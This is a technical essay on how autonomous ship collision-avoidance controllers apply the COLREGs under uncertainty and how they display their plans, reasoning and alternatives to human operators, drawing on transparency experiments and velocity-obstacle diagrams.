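The crew of a stand-on ship often know which rule applies but not whether the other crew will follow it. Rule 17 requires them to hold course and speed at first. They may act alone "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, and they must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship cannot prevent a collision by itself. If the ships are crossing and the stand-on crew act before they must, they should avoid turning to port for a ship on their own port side.

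Suspicion triggers Rule 34(d), even though it does not meet the "apparent" test. When ships in sight of each other are approaching, a crew who do not understand the other ship's intentions, or who doubt that it is doing enough to avoid collision, must immediately sound at least five short and rapid blasts on the whistle. They may add at least five short flashes of light. Suppose the controller on a stand-on ship estimates a 60 per cent chance that the other ship will turn in time. That is doubt, so the ship must sound the signal, but it may not yet manoeuvre. An operator ashore may not hear the whistle, so the screen should show whether the ship has sounded it.

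The moment when the stand-on ship must act is hard to calculate. In the crossing encounter considered earlier, a 60-degree turn by the give-way ship after ten minutes still leaves 0.47 miles between the ships, so its last chance to avoid a collision by its own action comes later. The exact time depends on how quickly the give-way ship can turn, which the stand-on crew can only estimate. In *A COLREG-compliant ship collision alert system for stand-on vessels*, Du, Valdez Banda and colleagues base an alarm on the other ship's estimated intention, how the conflict is developing and the remaining manoeuvring margin.

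Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or to "allow more time to assess the situation". When a controller's confidence is low, its operator can therefore ask for a lower speed as well as a turn.

### One degree from the line

Suppose own ship is steering 330 degrees at 15 knots, and a target 3 miles away on the port bow is steering north at 10 knots. The bearing is steady, and the ships will collide in 22 minutes. Seen from the target, own ship is 111.5 degrees to starboard of the bow, one degree short of the overtaking line. The ships are therefore crossing, and the target must keep clear because it has own ship to starboard, while own ship keeps its course and speed. But if the target's heading is wrong by two degrees and is really 358 degrees, own ship is 113.5 degrees from the target's bow. Own ship is then overtaking and must keep clear instead.

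The angle depends on the target's heading, which radar does not measure directly. Radar tracks the direction a ship moves, which wind or current can shift several degrees away from where the bow points. If the heading error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the probability of a crossing is Φ(1/4), or 60 per cent.

Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking at night if its crew could see the other ship's stern light but neither of its sidelights. The technical annex to the rules lets each of these lights fade out over as much as 5 degrees beyond its sector, so an observer between about 107.5 and 117.5 degrees from the other ship's bow may see both the stern light and a sidelight. A better camera would therefore not necessarily settle whether a ship is overtaking.

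The next table gives the passing distances in nautical miles if each ship either holds course or turns immediately. The target's 90-degree turn is one its crew might make if they thought they had to give way.

| | Target holds course | Target turns 90° to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship holds course | Collision | 0.8 |
| Own ship turns 30° to starboard | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A controller that acted on the likelier reading would hold own ship's course. If that reading were wrong, the target would correctly hold its course too, and neither ship would act. Turning gives a wider pass in both columns. The detour lasts about 13 minutes, by which time own ship has drawn level with the target and can return to 330 degrees, passing a mile ahead.

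The case against acting on the 60 per cent chance of a crossing does not depend on this particular geometry. Under Rule 13, a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is and keep clear. A 40 per cent chance of overtaking is doubt in any ordinary sense of the word, so the 60 per cent figure shows that the default applies but does not otherwise affect who gives way. An operator who sees only "overtaking, keep clear" cannot tell whether the controller measured an overtaking or assumed one, and may cancel the turn because the target looks like a crossing ship. The display should therefore show both the doubt and the default, for example: "Crossing or overtaking uncertain. Treated as overtaking (Rule 13): own ship keeps clear." The support for this wording comes from the rules and geometry, not from trials with navigators.

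The weak point in the argument is the word "any", because a controller that works with probabilities almost never reaches zero doubt. Its designers therefore have to choose a level below which doubt no longer counts. If the estimate of the target's heading has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, a 5 per cent threshold means that own ship must assume it is overtaking from 6.6 degrees before the line, and a 1 per cent threshold widens that band to 9.3 degrees. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 degree narrows the 5 per cent band to 1.6 degrees, so better knowledge of the target's heading helps much more than a looser threshold.

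### The view from the ship ahead

Suppose the operator is responsible for the slower ship, and the faster one is coming up on its starboard quarter. The slower ship knows its own heading and can measure the other's bearing to about a degree, so it doubts whether it is being overtaken only when the other ship is very close to the line 22.5 degrees abaft its beam. Rule 13 has no default for that doubt, because its clause on doubt applies only to a ship that may be overtaking another.

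Either assumption could be wrong. If the slower ship holds its course because it assumes it is being overtaken, but the other crew think they are the stand-on ship in a crossing, the ships collide. If the slower ship gives way and the other crew also keep clear, both ships manoeuvre. The second mistake is safer. With the roles in the table exchanged, a 90-degree turn by the slower ship leaves at least 0.8 miles between the ships whatever the faster ship does, whereas holding course leaves either 2.8 miles or none.

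A display should show clearly and early that the rules supply no default here. After an investigation into a 2002 collision in the Dover Strait, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency reminded mariners that they may act early, before the steering rules for an encounter apply. A small change of speed at 8 miles can prevent the doubt from arising.

An estimate of how the other crew see the encounter would also help. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022) describes a network of linked probabilities that infers this from a ship's behaviour. The network allows for different ways a crew might interpret or break the rules, and it adjusts its starting assumptions to the location and the relative size of the ships. An operator could learn from its output that the other crew probably expect own ship to give way, but this would not change the duty that the rules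 assign.

### Caution in crowded water

One objection is that defaults like these work for two ships in open water but cause trouble in dense traffic, where a cautious turn or stop for one ship can put own ship in the path of another. Patil and colleagues' planner stops the ship when it finds no acceptable velocity, and allowing for larger sensor errors leaves it with fewer acceptable velocities. In a busy lane with a ship close astern, stopping for a doubtful target creates a definite risk of being hit from behind.

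The default for overtaking requires a ship to keep clear but doesn't specify the manoeuvre. In the example above, own ship could stay on its original course and slow from 15 to 10 knots, which would take it 1.8 miles behind the target. That may be the better choice if there is a third ship to starboard. Rule 8 recommends a change of course alone only where there is enough sea room and the turn does not lead to another close-quarters situation. Defaults also help ships to coordinate. When two crews each doubt whether they are meeting head-on, both turn to starboard and pass safely. This fails if one crew acts instead on its own estimate that its ship is the stand-on vessel.

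The objection still applies when several ships are involved. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the COLREGs provide rules only for pairs of ships. Own ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another at the same time. The paper's planner extends the pairwise rules to any number of ships and ranks avoiding a collision above strict compliance. It bases this ranking on Rule 2, which allows a departure from the rules when special circumstances make it "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Congestion that is merely inconvenient does not meet that condition. When duties conflict, the display should name both ships and both duties, since a single rule label would hide the conflict from the operator.

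### What a rule label can show

A label such as "Rule 15: give way" is short, and every qualified navigator knows what it means. It gives the operator own ship's duty, the manoeuvre to expect and what the other crew should be expecting. Zhang and colleagues recommend going further, with displays that trace a decision back to the rules behind it. A trace lists the conditions that the controller checked on the way to the label. For the original crossing encounter, it might look like this:

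| Condition | Value in the encounter | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The ships are in sight of each other | Camera shows the target at 4 miles | Rule 3, which does not mention cameras |
| There is a risk of collision | CPA 0.36 miles, limit 0.5 | Designer |
| The ships are not meeting head-on | Target 45° off the bow, limit 10° | Designer |
| Neither ship is overtaking | Each is 45° off the other's bow, limit 112.5° | Rule 13 |
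| The turn is early and substantial | 40°, with 15 minutes left | Designer |

Designers have to set most of these limits because the rules leave them open. Rule 14 applies when the other ship is "ahead or nearly ahead". *Staying on Spec* (2026), which develops a method for monitoring rule compliance under uncertainty, sets this at 10 degrees on either side of the bow. The small-boat controller discussed earlier used 5 degrees. With a target 7 degrees off the port bow, the first system could report a head-on meeting and the second a crossing in which own ship stands on. Each would cite a real rule without showing that the result depended on a designer's setting.

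Timing causes the same difficulty. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), an encounter counts only after it has lasted for a set period. The give-way ship must then manoeuvre within a second set period and remove the collision risk within twice that period. A computer can check this rule, but the designers decide how long "ample time" is. If they chose five minutes, a controller in the crossing encounter could wait the full five minutes before making its 40-degree turn, pass at 0.70 miles instead of 1.21, and still get the same "Rule 15" label as a controller that turned at once.

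Working navigators mostly oppose writing such numbers into the rules. In *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) asked 223 licensed deck officers whether the existing text or an amended version would better preserve safety among remotely operated or autonomous ships with nobody aboard. Officers could also rate the two as equal. The table lists the amendments that replaced a vague term with a number.

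| Rule and term | Number proposed | Officers who preferred the existing text |
|---|---|---|
| 2, when to depart from the rules | CPA 0.5 miles, TCPA 6 minutes | 80% |
| 7, risk of collision | CPA 0.5 miles, TCPA 6 minutes | 91% |
| 8, a readily apparent change of course | At least 15° | 93% |
| 8, safe distance | At least 0.5 miles | 88% |
| 16, early action | At 2 miles in open water, 1 mile in restricted water | 83% |
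| 17, when the stand-on ship acts | CPA 0.5 miles, TCPA 6 minutes | 83% |

The officers commented that the right values depend on the ship, the traffic and the weather. Half a mile is a different margin for a sailing boat than for a loaded supertanker. The sample came through maritime organisations and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent all officers. An officer who rejects 15 degrees might also accept 30. But the crossing encounter supports the officers' concern. A turn of 15 degrees would meet the proposed minimum and bring the ships within 0.25 miles of each other, closer than if own ship had not turned. If a risk of collision required both a CPA under 0.5 miles and a TCPA under 6 minutes, there would officially be no risk for the first nine minutes. By then, a 40-degree turn would leave less than 0.3 miles between the ships.

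A controller has to use a number in place of a word like "ample", even if the law doesn't give one. The officers' objection is a good reason to show these numbers. If the display reads "Risk of collision: CPA 0.36, alarm limit 0.5" instead of just "Risk of collision: yes", an experienced operator can see that the limit is too small for a supertanker.

### When crews depart from the rules

A "COLREG-compliant" badge on a proposed manoeuvre doesn't guarantee that the manoeuvre is a good one, though it suggests so. Under Rule 2, a crew who follow the other rules are still answerable if they neglect a precaution that good seamanship or the particular situation calls for. The badge also doesn't show whether the other vessel's crew will comply, and crews often have habits that differ from the rules.

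CHIRP, a British programme for confidential incident reports, reviewed a case in which a ferry passed 70 metres from another vessel. It suggested that tight schedules may have contributed, and noted that ferries in some busy areas may develop a local custom of holding their course and expecting everyone else to keep clear, even where the COLREGs require the opposite. In Puget Sound, on the American west coast, ferries that meet head-on sometimes pass starboard to starboard, the reverse of what Rule 14 requires. This custom may work because the ferry captains and pilots there know one another, but a controller from elsewhere would not share their understanding.

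Norwegian experience is less favourable to the badge. Pleasure craft there routinely depart from the crossing rules around small passenger ferries, and some incidents involving one such ferry, the Ole III, came partly from confusion about who had to give way. The risk of an incident was higher when the ferry used active strategies, such as keeping its course and speed, than when it used passive ones. Rule 17 initially requires a stand-on ship to keep its course and speed. This is a correlation from one ferry among small boats, and its crew may have kept course and speed more often in encounters that were already difficult. Even so, the manoeuvre with the better claim to the badge was associated with more incidents. *Safe Vessel Operations*, a study of how navigators interpret the safe-speed rule, repeats a similar warning that autonomous ships which follow the legal reading too strictly might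 sometimes make an encounter more dangerous.

Designers could make the controller account for ships that depart from the rules. According to *Safe and efficient maneuvering of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS)* (2022), mariners sometimes deviate from the steering rules for efficiency, or out of courtesy to a less manoeuvrable ship. The paper estimates how likely this is in different situations. Its proposed controller would wait longer before suggesting its own manoeuvre when an approaching ship is likely to give way even though the rules do not require it to.

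Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to act early. Waiting for the other ship to give way as a courtesy is a gamble that the more likely reading of its intentions is correct. In the crossing encounter, a five-minute wait reduces the passing distance by half a mile if the other crew hold their course, as they are entitled to. The wait may also make them doubt own ship's intentions, sound five blasts and begin a manoeuvre of their own. CHIRP's reviewers concluded that expecting other vessels to deviate from the rules increases risk. If a controller does wait, the screen should show that the controller is relying on the other ship to give way without being obliged to, and when own ship will turn regardless.

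## Transparency: which of the controller's workings to show

Information about the rules alone could fill much of the screen: own ship's duty, the conditions behind it, the designer's limits and any doubt about the encounter. The sensors and the planner can add dozens more items. An operator who has spent the last twenty minutes attending to another ship cannot read all of this before the turn should start, so designers have to choose what to show first. Researchers study this choice under the name "transparency".

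### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means showing what the controller perceives, concludes, plans and expects. It is meant to support situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them, and projecting what comes next. In the crossing encounter, an operator reaches level 1 by noticing the target 4 miles away on the starboard bow. The operator reaches level 2 by understanding that own ship must give way and is about to cross 0.36 miles ahead of the target, and level 3 by foreseeing that a 40-degree turn will take own ship 1.21 miles astern of it.

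An explanation covers why the controller made its choice. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) distinguishes transparency from explanation by time and purpose. Transparency concerns the present and the future, and supports situation awareness. Explanation mostly concerns the past, and builds the operator's mental model, a general understanding of how the controller works. For example, an officer who learns in a debriefing that the controller avoids small turns will understand its next proposal faster, even though that knowledge isn't about the ships now on the radar.

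The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American committee report written mainly with military operations in mind, makes the same distinction. The committee thinks that people under time pressure will decide mostly from the live display, and that explanations will help them on later occasions. If there is time to read an explanation, it can affect the current decision. A crossing with 15 minutes left falls between these two cases.

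The committee also describes a disagreement about when to provide transparency. Some researchers want more of it in real time, because a system that keeps learning will no longer match its operator's mental model. Others expect operators to be too busy to inspect the system during an operation, and prefer to explain its workings in training beforehand and in reviews afterwards. The case for real-time transparency is weaker if a ship's controller changes only at scheduled software updates, since its operators can retrain each time. The concern that operators will be too busy is weaker in open water, where they may have several minutes, than in a harbour entrance.

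In practice, transparency and explainability overlap, because both cover why a system acts as it does. Many maritime researchers expect a transparent system to make clear what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, and Zhang and colleagues treat automation transparency as another name for explainable AI. A label such as "crossing, CPA 0.36" gives the reason for turning, and it belongs on a transparent display because it is one of the controller's conclusions. To understand why the ship is turning 40 degrees instead of 60, the operator also needs a comparison between manoeuvres, like the contrastive explanations studied in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026).

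### From the bridge to the screen

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the Norwegian classification society DNV, and several colleagues developed the best-documented set of transparency layers for ships. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the work began on real bridges, where the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators. They used goal-directed task analysis, which breaks a job into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. They applied it both to navigators who avoid collisions themselves and to navigators who supervise a controller.

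The result was a long list of information that a supervisor might need. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that the list did not specify how much of it to show, or when. Showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, while showing single items would leave the controller's reasoning unclear.

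Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, sorted the list using a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The model divides information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers had used it to decide which parts of a job to automate. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, also uses it to decide which information an automated system should disclose. For a collision-avoidance controller, the first three stages produce a set of detected objects, a risk assessment and a planned manoeuvre, which the ship carries out in the fourth.

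The layers follow the reverse order of the controller's processing. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the controller can avoid the collision, so the minimum display shows its decision and planned actions. A second layer adds the analysis behind the decision, and a third adds the input data. The implementation stage has no layer because the controller processes no information at that stage.

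Their illustrations show a radar screen with own ship in a head-on encounter. In the decision layer, the letters "GW" indicate that own ship intends to give way, and a line shows its planned track over three six-minute steps. A side panel lists the current and next actions, including speed. Here the next action is a 12-degree turn to starboard.

The analysis layer colours the ship on a collision course red, and colours another ship orange because the controller must account for it during the turn. Labels give the encounter type and vessel type. A ring around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes, and tables list the factors the controller used to set a safe speed and further data on the targets. The acquisition layer marks and classifies every ship the controller has detected, and reports the status of the sensors.

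Two licensed navigators with 5 and 19 years at sea reviewed the layers in five traffic situations. They thought aloud about how the controller would solve each conflict, rather than how they would solve it themselves. This is the right question for a test of transparency, because an operator can understand a plan and still disagree with it. Two reviewers can find a confusing symbol or a missing item, but they cannot show that the layers improve supervision.

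### Three levels of agent transparency

A second model starts from the operator's awareness instead of the system's processing. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, review and extend a scheme that Chen and others proposed in 2014 for people working with robots and software agents. It has three levels, which match Endsley's:

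- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considers.
- Level 3 covers its projections, the predicted consequences of its plan, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about these.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the transparency levels are independent. A display could include level 3 without level 2, for instance by showing where the ships will pass but not why own ship is turning.

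The table below applies both models to the crossing encounter. The last row uses the probability calculated earlier for a target whose speed is uncertain by 2 knots.

| On the screen | Layer (van de Merwe) | Level (Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| "Give way"; course 000° now, 040° next, speed 12 knots | Decision | 1 |
| Planned track in six-minute steps | Decision | 1 |
| Target in red: crossing, motor vessel, CPA 0.36, TCPA 15 | Analysis | 2 |
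| Open water all round for the next six minutes | Analysis | 2 |
| Identity and type of every ship detected | Acquisition | 1 |
| Radar, AIS and cameras working | Acquisition | 1 |
| Own ship will pass 1.21 miles astern of the target in 11.5 minutes | None of its own | 3 |
| 86% chance of passing more than a mile apart | None | 3 |

The models cover much of the same information, but Chen and colleagues' model gives the expected result its own level, while the layers leave the operator to infer it from the planned track. Suppose the controller proposed a 12-degree turn in the crossing encounter, like the one in the head-on illustration. The decision layer would show "GW" and a track bending to starboard, which looks correct, but the ships would pass only 0.12 miles (about 230 metres) apart. An experienced officer could work this out from the radar, but a passive operator who had just turned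 to this ship might miss it. The predicted passing distance takes up very little space and would expose the mistake immediately, so there is a good case for including it in the minimum layer.

Uncertainty also belongs at more than one level. Chen and colleagues put it in level 3 because projections depend on factors that nobody knows precisely. The National Academies' committee uses Endsley and Jones's finer scheme, which distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from missing, late or conflicting sensor readings, and comprehension uncertainty comes from how the system combines and classifies them. Projection uncertainty is about future events, and decision uncertainty is about whether the chosen action will have the desired result.

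These four kinds correspond closely to the claims a confidence figure might refer to: that the track is right, that the encounter is a crossing, that the target will hold its course, and that the turn will work. The finer scheme suits ships better. In the encounter one degree from the overtaking line, the main doubt was which rule applied. A display that showed uncertainty only for the passing distance could have presented "crossing" as a fact.

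### What 34 navigators understood

The main experiment on the layers is van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). In it, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and used four levels of transparency, which varied how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data the navigators could see.

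| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | Worsened, except that transparency cancelled the effect on level 2 |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worsened |
| Time to comprehend the decision and plan | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Worsened |

The level 2 result is the most encouraging for designers because, with enough transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. In the design paper, the complex situations were those in which obstacles kept own ship from making certain manoeuvres. An operator has the most trouble guessing a controller's reasons in these situations, because the obvious turn may be impossible.

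How much the extra reading time matters depends on the encounter. In the crossing considered here, each minute of delay reduces the passing distance of the 40-degree turn by 0.1 miles. If the controller waits for approval and the operator needs an extra half-minute to read its reasoning, the passing distance of 1.21 miles shrinks by 0.05 miles, or about 4 per cent. If the controller had first detected the same target at 1 mile instead of 4, an immediate 40-degree turn would give a passing distance of only 0.30 miles, and the same half-minute would reduce it by 17 per cent. Van de Merwe and colleagues likewise advise developers to be careful about extending transparency to time-critical uses.

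The experiment measured navigators' understanding of the system, which is necessary for good supervision but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may understand a bad plan and still let it run. The traffic situations also left out bad weather and technical failures, and never put own ship in conflict with more than one ship at a time. The results therefore provide little evidence about the acquisition layer's main use, which is to help an operator notice when the controller is working from poor data.

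A bridge simulator study at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, which Zhang and colleagues review, provides a small piece of evidence for showing more of the input. With radar data and a limited camera view, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre than with radar data alone, slowing down before making a sharp turn. The operator also said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. Seeing more of the surroundings changed the decision, even though no layer had explained the controller's reasoning.

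### Projections and passive decisions

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested a different set of layers (labels, diagrams and simulations) with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks questions about the situation. They also measured participants' satisfaction with the layers.

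Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness. This fits the argument for displaying the predicted passing distance, but a preference is weaker evidence than better decisions. Some of the missing evidence comes from a study, described by Chen and colleagues, in which participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. When the display added the robot's predictions to its plans and reasons, participants were better at forecasting what the robot would do. They also understood its reasoning better, although the display accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension. Workload did not change. A prediction may help people understand a plan because it shows what the plan is meant to achieve.

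In Madsen and colleagues' experiment, however, the layers did not improve awareness uniformly across the three levels. This result is less favourable than van de Merwe and colleagues' in 2024, and the different tasks may explain part of the difference. Van de Merwe and colleagues' navigators had to interpret what the system displayed, so more information about the system helped directly. A simulator also requires attention to the traffic, and every extra layer competes for that attention. The measuring technique may matter too, since an operator who knows that the passing distance is always on the screen has little reason to memorise it and could score badly when the screen goes blank. The two experiments are not fully independent, because van de Merwe is an author of both.

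Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This would do the most harm under a veto arrangement, where the turn goes ahead unless the operator stops it. A clear picture of a safe outcome might discourage people from checking how the controller arrived at it, but the experiment does not establish this as the cause. Participants might also have been passive because the proposed manoeuvres looked good, in which case leaving the controller alone was sensible. Distinguishing between these explanations requires trials in which some of the controller's proposals are wrong.

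### Whether more is better

Reviews of transparency in other fields are mostly favourable. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies from safety-critical fields and found a promising effect on performance, without extra workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. An operator watching a controller does both. The National Academies' committee cites another review, of 15 studies, which found significant support for using transparency to remedy the problems people have when they lose touch with what the automation is doing.

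One of the experiments behind this optimism tested the three-level model directly. College students reviewed plans that a software agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles, and some of the plans were wrong. According to the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning to the basic plan increased correct acceptances by 11 per cent and correct rejections by 12 per cent. Adding projections and their uncertainty increased correct acceptances by only another 2 per cent but correct rejections by 14 per cent. This last addition mainly helped people catch bad plans, which is what a ship's operator would want. Participants took no longer to respond. In a later version with a slightly different interface, performance was again best with the most information, but participants took longer to respond, as the ship navigators did when they saw the controller's reasoning.

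Chen and colleagues also report a case in which one added detail removed the benefit. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route. Participants who also saw the age performed about the same as those who saw no reason and were about as complacent. They also reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the reason alone.

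The cause was probably ambiguity, since a participant could not easily tell whether fog from an hour earlier was still there. A ship's display has many similarly ambiguous items, such as the age of the last AIS message or a sensor marked "degraded". Each is true and relevant, but an operator needs to know what it implies. For example, "target could be 200 metres from the position shown" is easier to use than "AIS position 40 seconds old".

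Participants in that RoboLeader experiment had no information about the alternative route. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons gave little benefit and seemed to worsen the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency. An officer on a ship's bridge is like the participants in the second experiment, able to assess the encounter independently by radar and by eye. A passive operator ashore who has only just turned their attention to the ship is closer to those in the first, and may gain more from a short reason. Researchers have not tested this comparison at sea.

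The most serious evidence against a general rule that transparency helps comes from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. In the first two, they made the workings of individual controllers, interlocks and protection systems visible, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation ran whole procedures, and the crews did not perform better when dedicated displays showed what it was doing.

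A collision-avoidance controller resembles the third case more than the first two because it takes over a procedure: it interprets an encounter, picks a rule and turns the ship. An autopilot that holds a heading is only a component. But one failed replication doesn't prove that transparency is useless for automation that takes over procedures. The third experiment, unlike the other two, also used separate displays for the agent, and Endsley's warnings, as van de Merwe summarises them, include that transparency can fail when it is poorly integrated. Crews may have had to look away from the plant to learn what the automation was doing. If that was the cause, drawing the planned track on the radar picture should work better than putting it in another window. Endsley's other warnings are that useful information can get lost among the rest and that transparency has little effect if the operator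 has no means of control.

The positive ship experiment is consistent with the nuclear result, because navigators who had to interpret a display are easier to help than crews who had to run a plant. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in their review of 100 maritime studies, with explanations improving operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. The effect on trust depended on how reliable and predictable the system was, how well it supported the task, and prior training. They also repeat an earlier criticism that most guidelines on trust and transparency are based on subjective experience instead of experiments.

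The evidence therefore suggests that operators understand a controller better when they can see its plan, the reason for it and its expected result, provided they have time to read them. It gives much less reason to expect that each further detail will help, or that better understanding will lead to better intervention, so it does not support a general rule that more transparency is better.

Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive display. Software would estimate the operator's workload, trust and awareness and combine these with the traffic, the weather and the quality of the communication link. It would then choose between showing an overview, a rationale, information about uncertainty, alternative actions and instructions for an emergency takeover. This could keep a busy operator's screen simple, but the operator would have to trust a second system to choose what to show. If the software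 mistook a confused operator for a busy one, it might hide the reasoning just when the operator needed it. A simpler design would always show the plan and expected result, and let the operator open the analysis and input data on request. The National Academies' committee lists the choice between continuous, sequential and on-demand display as an open research question.

### Whether the layers showed confidence

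None of the layers in van de Merwe and colleagues' design paper includes a confidence value. The closest item is the sensor status in the acquisition layer, which shows whether a radar is working but not how accurate its tracks are. The abstract for the 2024 experiment lists decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters. Madsen and colleagues' abstract mentions labels, diagrams and simulations, but no probability or other measure of confidence.

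The navigators' gains in awareness are evidence for showing a plan and its reasons, but not for or against putting a percentage beside them. Results from other experiments are mixed. In the military robot study, marking the uncertain items on the display brought no further benefit. In the simple ship-avoidance task of *When Transparency Fails*, a single confidence measure changed neither how often people followed the advice nor how safely they manoeuvred. Neither study tested a figure like an 86 per cent chance of passing more than a mile from a particular ship. The robot's display marked uncertainty about what the robot had perceived, and the measure in the ship-avoidance task was linked to the difficulty of each trial.

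## Alternatives: showing what else the ship could do

A display that shows only the controller's plan and its expected result gives the operator one manoeuvre to accept or refuse. An operator who refuses it needs another quickly, because delay reduces the passing distance. Most planners compare many manoeuvres before proposing one, so designers can choose how much of that comparison to show.

The simplest display shows one proposed route, such as the 40-degree turn. A short list adds one or two other manoeuvres, such as slowing to 5 knots on the present course. If own ship could slow down instantly, it would pass 1.26 miles astern of the target, almost the same as the 1.21 miles for the turn. The most complete option is a solution-space display, a diagram of every course and speed the ship could adopt, with the dangerous ones marked.

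*A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares these designs by what they let the operator do. An operator shown one route can accept it or take over, and one shown a list can also pick another entry. Only a display of all the dangerous manoeuvres lets operators check a manoeuvre of their own before trying it. Of the 14 types of planning algorithm compared, only velocity obstacle methods could fully support every design.

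### Building the velocity obstacle

Huang (2019), in *Supporting Human-Machine Interaction in Ship Collision Avoidance Systems*, builds the velocity obstacle, the cone of dangerous velocities described earlier, one moment at a time. Put own ship at the origin and let **q**(*t*) be the target's position after a time *t*. The constant velocities that would put own ship within a chosen radius *R* of the target at that moment fill a disc:

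$$\text{centre} = \frac{\mathbf{q}(t)}{t}, \qquad \text{radius} = \frac{R}{t}$$

In the crossing encounter, the target will be 2.83 miles north and 0.33 miles east of own ship's starting position after 15 minutes. For a separation of half a mile, the disc for that moment is centred on a velocity of 11.3 knots north and 1.3 knots east and has a radius of 2 knots. Own ship's velocity of 12 knots north is 1.5 knots from the centre and so inside the disc, which means the ships will be less than half a mile apart then.

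The discs for all future times merge into the cone. Its tip is the target's velocity, because the distance between the ships would never change if own ship matched it. Velocities near the tip lead to a collision only in the distant future, so Huang lets the operator set a warning time, and the display leaves out any collision later than that.

At 12 knots, the cone in this encounter rules out every course between 3.4 degrees to port and 21.5 degrees to starboard. On the present course, it rules out every speed from 7.8 to 12.9 knots. The method also works for a target that turns, if the controller can predict its track. If the controller has several possible tracks with a probability for each, Huang draws a region for every track. The chance of a collision at any point is the sum of the probabilities of the regions that cover that point.

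### A ship that turns slowly

The basic velocity obstacle method assumes that own ship changes its velocity instantly. If own ship instead takes six minutes to slow steadily from 12 to 5 knots, it travels 0.35 miles further north than the basic method predicts, and the passing distance falls from 1.26 miles to 0.95.

Huang and colleagues use a generalised version that works with commands instead of velocities. A command is a desired heading and speed, which an automatic steering controller then tries to reach. A model of the ship's inertia and water resistance predicts own ship's track **p**(*t*) under the present command. The planner then estimates how far a change in the command, Δ**u**, would shift the ship by each future time. The change is dangerous if, at any time *t*,

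$$\lVert \mathbf{p}(t) + H(t)\,\Delta\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{q}(t) \rVert < R$$

The matrix *H*(*t*) describes how the ship responds to a new command. It is close to zero for the first few seconds, when the command has barely moved the ship, and grows as the ship turns. The equation treats the response as proportional to the command, so it is less accurate for large changes in the command.

Huang compared the two versions in 12 simulated head-on meetings that began 5 to 16 ship lengths apart. The basic version kept the required distance in six and issued up to eight successive commands. The generalised version kept it in all 12 with one command each. Using a single command also fits Rule 8's warning against a succession of small alterations. At 16 lengths both versions succeeded with one command, so the generalised version's advantage is mostly at close range.

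### Reading and overriding the diagram

Huang and colleagues give the operator a diagram with changes of heading on the horizontal axis, port on the left, and changes of speed on the vertical axis. Red areas mark commands that lead to a collision. The centre represents no change, so if it is red, the ship needs to act. A red asterisk marks the controller's proposed manoeuvre.

In his thesis, Huang had to correct the position of the centre, which at first represented the last command instead of the ship's actual motion. While the ship was still turning to follow that command, a suggestion could appear to the right of the centre but make the ship turn left.

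The controller places the asterisk by three rules in order of priority. It returns to the planned route if that is safe. Otherwise, it keeps the present command if that is safe. If neither is safe, it looks for the smallest safe change, penalizing speed changes much more heavily than heading changes.

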